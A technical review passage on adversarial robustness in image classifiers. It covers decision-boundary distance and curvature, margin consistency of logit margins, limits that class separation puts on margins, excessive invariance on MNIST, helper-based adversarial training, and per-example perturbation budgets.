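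The distances that Paiton and colleagues measured in the closest direction agree well with those of Ding and colleagues. At perturbation lengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained network had robust accuracies of 65.4%, 36.3% and 2.7%, while Ding and colleagues' network trained with a fixed budget of 0.5 had 65.6%, 33.2% and 2.3%. The two groups used different attacks and architectures, so a large error in either set of distances is less likely.

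For each image, Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random combinations of these directions and used binary search to find the boundary along each one. The distance grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, so the nearby boundary usually formed a continuous surface instead of isolated spikes. However, they counted only boundary points with valid pixel values, which in some cases left as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the standard network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Distant boundary points are more likely to require invalid pixel values, so the remaining distances are probably too short on average.

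A boundary that is close in many directions makes margin training harder, because MMA and DyART use only one boundary point per image in each update. After the boundary moves away at that point, a point in another direction may become the closest. The 50 directions can also lead to different wrong classes. Adversarial training spread them more evenly over the wrong classes for images from eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50, and from six of the ten in a larger network. An untargeted attack then has more ways to move toward a class that is not the easiest to reach, which is the problem that weakened PGD against MMA.

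### Curvature of the boundary

Paiton and colleagues measured how strongly the boundary bends at the points they found, using 50 images and ten directions per image. The principal curvatures at each point describe the bending along perpendicular directions within the boundary. The size of a curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits the bend, so a flat boundary has a curvature of zero. Curvature is positive where the boundary bends toward the image and negative where it bends away.

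Positive curvature has an upper limit at the boundary point closest to the image. If the boundary bent around the image more tightly than a circle centred on the image and passing through that point, some other boundary point would be closer.

The boundary had curvatures of both signs at every point. It was flatter in the adversarially trained network, near the images and at points between two test images. In the standard network, the average curvature near images tended to be more negative. Both networks had larger curvatures along directions that led to nearby boundaries than along random ones. The difference between the networks was also larger along the directions to nearby boundaries, so testing only random directions would have understated the effect of adversarial training.

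Calculating curvature requires the network's scores to have second derivatives, so Paiton and colleagues replaced ReLU with ELU, a smooth alternative, and report that this hardly changed accuracy. They repeated the experiment on a much larger WideResNet, using ten images and eight directions, and the curvatures were largely similar. Distances were larger in the adversarially trained WideResNet than in the ResNet-50, but the training method affected both distance and curvature more than the architecture did.

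They argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong, and test them on spheres, where every principal curvature equals one divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, a formula from Poole and colleagues had an average error of 0.1. The formula gets all nine curvatures right, and the error comes entirely from an extra zero it gives for the direction perpendicular to the surface. The criticism of a formula by Moosavi-Dezfooli is stronger, since its average error was about 150.

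Paiton and colleagues' printed formula for the second derivatives of the boundary has a wrong index in one mixed derivative. The sphere test cannot reveal this error because all mixed derivatives of a sphere's defining function are zero. The error also has no effect if one first rotates the coordinates so that the last axis is perpendicular to the boundary. They suggest a change of coordinates for numerical stability, so the error may not have affected their measurements.

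### When the logit margin ranks images correctly

Computing any of these distances takes many passes through the network, while computing the logit margin takes one. The logit margin does not measure how steeply the scores change with the input, but Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that it ranks images well by their distance to the decision boundary in most adversarially trained networks.

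A network is margin-consistent if, of any two images, the one with the larger input-space margin also has the larger logit margin. This condition holds exactly when, for every perturbation budget, some threshold on the logit margin separates robust images from non-robust ones. A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee margin consistency. If the scores change by at most one unit per unit of distance, an image at distance 1 from the decision boundary can have a logit margin of 1 while another at distance 2 has a logit margin of only 0.5.

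They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how close a network comes to this condition. This correlation is the share of image pairs that have the same order under both margins minus the share that have opposite orders. Without ties, a correlation of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs have the same order under both.

They tested 32 networks for l-infinity robustness, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. They estimated the input-space margin for all 10,000 test images using the FAB attack with no limit on the perturbation size. They measured both margins from the predicted class, so a misclassified image has a positive margin instead of zero. As a check, they compared the share of correctly classified images with estimated margins above 8/255 to the accuracy under AutoAttack. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

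Thirty of the networks had correlations between 0.68 and 0.85. The two exceptions were MMA, at 0.28, and DyART, at 0.43. The next table shows how well the logit margin identifies images that are not robust at 8/255. The middle column gives the probability that a random non-robust image has a smaller logit margin than a random robust one. The last column gives the share of robust images wrongly flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the non-robust ones.

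| Network | Rank correlation | Correct order | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMA | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| DyART | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| The other 30 | 0.68 to 0.85 | 93.0% to 98.0% | 12.4% to 32.8% |

Low robustness does not explain the exceptions, because the DyART network had 64% robust accuracy, while a CIFAR-100 network with only 19% had a correlation of 0.83. Generated training images, which DyART used here, do not explain them either, since another network with the same architecture and generated images had a correlation of 0.74. Dividing each score gap by the distance between the two classes' last-layer weight vectors raised the correlations only to 0.32 for MMA and 0.45 for DyART.

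The choice of attack may partly explain MMA's low correlation. Ngnawé and colleagues used the untargeted version of FAB. Croce and Hein had found that this version missed adversarial examples for almost 5% of test images that the targeted version broke in the same MMA network. Wrong distances for so few images could not lower a correlation from 0.75 to 0.28. But FAB may also have overestimated other distances without moving them past 8/255, so it would be useful to repeat the measurement with targeted attacks.

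The training methods may also weaken the link. Fixed-budget training and TRADES use the scores at the same distance from every image, which may encourage the scores to change at similar rates around different images. MMA and DyART concentrate on points near the boundary, where the gap between the top two scores is close to zero. Their clean loss raises the score gap at the image itself, regardless of how far away the boundary is. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they suggest more generally that margin consistency arises when the layers before the last one preserve relative distances near the boundary.

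The last-layer features of the two exceptions, MMA and DyART, still contain information about distance. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the FAB distance from these features, using 5,000 training images with 1,000 of them held out for validation. The rank correlation between predicted and measured distances was 0.57 for MMA and 0.62 for DyART. False alarms fell to 51% for MMA and 33% for DyART.

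For the other networks, these results make confidence-based training rules look more reasonable than the earlier two-image example suggests. There, the image with the larger score gap was closer to the boundary, but at a correlation of 0.75, only about one pair in eight is reversed this way. However, the correlations come from test images and fully trained networks, while MAIL and MWPB apply their rules during training and use probability gaps instead of score gaps. A good ranking also doesn't show how far an image is from the boundary. The logit margin threshold that catches 95% of non-robust images was 1.69 in one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 in another, so a budget rule would need separate calibration for each network.

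Ngnawé and colleagues report similar results for l-infinity networks on ImageNet and for l2 networks on CIFAR-10. In a later study, *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish five types of lung tumour on 143 microscope slides. They compared the logit margin with distance in the last layer's features rather than in the input, and report rank correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. Those two quantities differ only by the norms of the last layer's weight differences, so they can agree closely even if a tiny change to the slide would alter the diagnosis.

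## How large a margin the data allow

All the training methods above treat a larger margin as an improvement, at least up to a threshold such as MMA's d_max, but the distance between images of different classes limits how large their margins can be. If two such images are a distance D apart and the network classifies both correctly, their margins add up to at most D. Otherwise some point on the line between them would lie within both margins, and the network would have to assign it to both classes.

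### Separation between the classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, turn this limit into a guarantee. They call a data distribution r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that a classifier with full accuracy and a margin of at least r then exists, by constructing it. For each class i, let

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest example of class i) / r

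and predict the class with the smallest value. For an example of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. A perturbation of size up to r changes each distance by at most r, and so each value by at most 1. After the perturbation f_y is at most 1 and the others are at least 1, so no other class can overtake y.

They then searched four data sets for the differently labeled images that are closest in the l-infinity norm. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of the ImageNet classes. The last column shows half the distance between the closest such pair of training images.

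| Data set | Usual budget | Closest training images | Closest test and training image | Margin possible for every training image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Apart from a few images, every usual budget is below the possible margin. The SVHN figures leave out three of 73,257 images, which are duplicates or very noisy, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases. The possible margin for CIFAR-10 is 27/255, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255, while for SVHN it is only one and a half times the budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that a classifier need not trade off accuracy against robustness on these data sets.

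### Unseen images and real training

The construction uses the distance to every example a class could produce. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can easily be wrong. Suppose a test image of a dog is 0.30 from the nearest training dog and 0.25 from the nearest training cat. The classifier predicts a cat even though the classes are as well separated as the table requires, because separation between classes doesn't make images of the same class close to each other.

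Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. They expect close pairs with different labels to be too rare to matter on these test sets. They also built proof-of-concept networks that are accurate and robust on some of the data sets, which suggests that neural networks can represent such classifiers.

Training may not reach the margins that the data allow. Training with a fixed budget of 24/255 collapsed on CIFAR-10, although a margin of 27/255 is possible for every training image, so conflicts between the labels probably don't explain the collapse.

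Even when training succeeds, much of the robustness does not carry over to new images. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy, on both clean and attacked images, for the three most robust methods they examined, including fixed-budget adversarial training and TRADES. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap for TRADES and improved its test results. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and emphasizes the amount of training data. This is consistent with the gain Xu and colleagues got from generated images and longer training.

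### Small changes that alter the true class

The separation figures cover only images in the data sets. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked outside the data sets for images altered within the budget that people would assign to a new class. A network whose margin extends past such an image still assigns the old label, which is now wrong. They call this failure excessive invariance.

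The researchers worked with MNIST, the only data set on which networks withstand large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to construct a perturbation of the maximum allowed size. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them gave the digit the same new label.

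At an l-infinity budget of 0.3, this happened for 21% of the automated images and 26% of the handmade ones. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. The label did not change for any unaltered digit.

A network can have a correct certificate and still disagree with people about these images. Zhang and colleagues had trained a network with a proven accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but agreed with the people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time.

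An ordinary network did better than adversarially trained ones on the digits that had really changed. On the successful automated images at 0.3, it agreed with the human labels in a third of cases, while a network with adversarial training at 0.3 never did. This comparison used only 21 images, but the pattern was the same for the 37 successful images at 0.4, where agreement was 51% for the ordinary network and 16% with adversarial training. Agreement also fell as Tramèr and colleagues raised the training budget, and even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 agreed with the human labels less often than the ordinary one.

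In the MNIST tests by Ding and colleagues, MMA and training with a growing budget both kept more than 84% accuracy at a budget of 0.4. If a person can turn most digits into another digit within that budget, a network with such a score must be wrong about many of the altered images, and higher robust accuracy at 0.4 is no longer an improvement.

A change of 0.3 can alter a digit's class even though the closest differently labelled training digits are 0.737 apart, because MNIST leaves out most of the images in between. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Separation within a data set therefore overstates the margin that the true classes allow. If the true class changes at a distance of 0.3, the margins of the original and altered images can add up to at most 0.3, so they can't both exceed 0.15.

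The test set does not reveal the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which the true class is the sign of a feature x1, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, x2, is 1 or −1. It is almost unrelated to the class in general, but it nearly always agrees with the class in this data set because of how the images were selected. A classifier that uses only x2 has high accuracy on the data set, even under perturbations of 0.99, although changing x1 by little more than 0.5 changes the true class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is such a feature because it helps to predict the digit 8 but does not define it.

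Randomly rotating and shifting the training digits makes such shortcuts less reliable. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but at large budgets they still did worse than an ordinary network. Replacing the norm with a better measure of similarity is also hard. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always matches human labels is as hard as the classification task itself, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using that distance would make no errors.

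The evidence for photographs is more limited. Tramèr and colleagues cite Sharif and colleagues, who found that perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and Tsipras and colleagues, who found that 32/255 was enough to blend one class into another. On ImageNet, Co and colleagues made a cat look like a shower-curtain print with a change of 16/255. These results suggest that a margin of 32/255, the largest d_max in the main MMA experiments, would be too large for some images, but they don't show that the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is too large.

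### Excess margin and helper examples

A margin can also be unnecessarily large in only some directions. The input-space margin is the distance to the closest point on the boundary, so moving the boundary further away elsewhere does not increase it. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, report that adversarial training makes the margin unnecessarily large along certain adversarial directions and that this lowers clean accuracy.

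Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds training examples with deliberately wrong labels. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes it as TRADES with a further loss term for these helper examples. A one-dimensional case shows how a wrong label can help. Suppose an image should withstand changes of 8/255, but training has pushed the boundary out to 20/255 in one direction. A helper example at 16/255 in that direction, labelled as another class, pulls the boundary back to somewhere between 8/255 and 16/255. The image can still withstand changes of 8/255, and there is more room for images of the other class.

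Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in accuracy without a loss of robustness. Two other groups used HAT to train versions of ResNet-18, in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels* (Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity, 2024) and *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022). Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in percent.

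| Data and experiment | Fixed budget | TRADES | HAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, Al-Najjar and colleagues | 84.96 / 47.17 | 84.09 / 50.26 | 85.45 / 49.68 |
| CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues | 83.50 / 47.67 | 81.57 / 48.33 | 85.95 / 47.28 |
| CIFAR-100, Al-Najjar and colleagues | 56.41 / 22.49 | 57.23 / 23.83 | 58.39 / 23.78 |
| SVHN, Liang and colleagues | 92.47 / 50.12 | 91.25 / 53.44 | 92.88 / 51.06 |

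HAT had the highest clean accuracy in all four rows and was more robust than fixed-budget training in three of them. Compared with TRADES, it gained 1.2 to 4.4 points of clean accuracy but lost up to 2.4 points of robust accuracy, so the claim of no loss in robustness holds only for CIFAR-100.

The comparison with TRADES does not isolate the effect of the helper examples. Both methods have a weight that favours robustness over clean accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 Al-Najjar and colleagues set it to 5 for TRADES and 2.5 for HAT. Lowering the weight in TRADES would alone raise clean accuracy and reduce robustness. HAT also uses a second network, trained only on clean images, as a teacher. Al-Najjar and colleagues propose a loss that uses such a teacher without helper examples, and it reached 86.33% clean and 50.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than HAT on both. They tried several weights for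 their own loss but kept the recommended ones for HAT, so the difference of 0.88 points may partly reflect tuning. Still, the result makes it doubtful that removing excess margin explains all of HAT's gain.

### What a budget does to the best boundary

Yang and colleagues' theorem covers classes that never come close to each other. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study two classes that overlap, so that some inputs could belong to either. Without an adversary, the best rule is the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class at every point. They ask how far the boundary moves when the classifier instead minimizes the error under perturbations of size up to ε.

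Their answer depends on the shape of the Bayes boundary. If it is smooth, the Hausdorff distance between the two decision regions (the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other) is at most a constant times ε. If it has corners, the limit is a constant times √ε, which is larger for small budgets. Two of the researchers had earlier proved a limit proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget ε of 8/255, ε^(1/(d+2)) is 0.999, so the old limit barely restricted the distance, while √ε is 0.18 and ε is 0.03. The constants still grow with the dimension.

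A disc in the plane shows why the boundary moves. Let the densities of the inner and outer class at distance s from the centre be 2 − s and s, up to s = 2, so the Bayes boundary is the circle of radius 1. If the classifier uses a circle of radius R, an adversary can cause errors on outer-class points closer than R + ε and on inner-class points beyond R − ε. At the best radius, a small change in R leaves the total of these errors the same:

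(R − ε) · (2 − (R − ε)) = (R + ε) · (R + ε)

The first factor on each side reflects the circumference of the circle where the errors change. The outer circle is longer, so shrinking the disc helps.

| Budget | Best radius | Added clean error, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | no disc | 8.3 |

For small budgets, the boundary moves by roughly ε, and the clean error grows with the square of that shift because the two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary. At a budget of 0.2, predicting the outer class everywhere causes fewer errors under attack than predicting the inner class within any disc, so the best classifier under attack never predicts the inner class. How much a given budget raises the clean error therefore depends on the size of the class's region.

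Morris and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Nakkiran, who proved that for one problem no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust. Nakkiran attributed this to linear classifiers being too simple, and the new theorem supports that view because it allows classifiers of any shape. But like the separation theorem, it describes the best classifier rather than the one that training finds.

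A second version of the theorem covers finite training sets, but for images with 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, even the weaker of its two limits would require more than 10^6,900 images if the unknown constants were 1. The theorem also assumes that the two densities are never both zero, which excludes the well-separated classes of Yang and colleagues. Overlapping classes look more like altered digits that people can read in two ways than like photographs with clear labels, which look closer to the separated case.

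### The case for per-example budgets

These are reasons to let the margin vary from image to image. The true class changes at different distances for different images, and a perturbation budget that does little harm near a long, smooth boundary can erase a small region.

A simple rule based only on the data would cap each image's budget at half the distance to the nearest training image of another class. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this cap would never fall below the usual budget of 8/255, so it would change nothing. If some CIFAR-10 images need a smaller budget, it is probably because networks have trouble learning them, or because the true class boundary is closer to them than the distances in the data set indicate.

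An image may have a small margin because another class is nearby or because training has not yet moved the boundary. The rules that raise or lower a budget with the network's current margin cannot distinguish these cases. A small budget is sensible in the first case, but in the second it leaves the network less robust than the data allow. For easy images the budget is too large instead, because a large d_max permits margins that extend past the point where the true class changes.

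Experiments suggest that giving images near the boundary smaller budgets mainly helps clean accuracy. Liang and colleagues gave correctly classified images a budget of 5/255, 10/255 or 15/255, with the smallest for those nearest the boundary, and did not perturb misclassified images. They first grouped the images by DeepFool distance, but in practice used the largest score as a quicker substitute. Raising the smallest budget from 3/255 to 7/255 increased accuracy under PGD only from 55.2% to 55.7%, and lowered clean accuracy from 85.2% to 84.8%. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the budget for images near the boundary hardly affects robustness.

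The complete method of Liang and colleagues reached 85.32% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.8 points above fixed-budget training. Its lead in robust accuracy was 2.9 points under PGD but only 0.8 under AutoAttack. It also uses a different loss and a teacher network, so even this small lead may not come from the budgets. The method that Wang and colleagues built on their finding gained 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points under AutoAttack over fixed-budget training, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It combines reduced budgets with a new consistency term, so its gains may not come from the budgets either.

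Adapting every budget to the current margin can reduce robustness much more. In results that Wang and colleagues collected from earlier papers for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, MMA had 60.6% clean accuracy and 18.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own fixed-budget network had 56.6% and 25.0%. The training recipes differ, but MMA's 6.6-point deficit under AutoAttack is large compared with the robustness gains from any of the milder rules.
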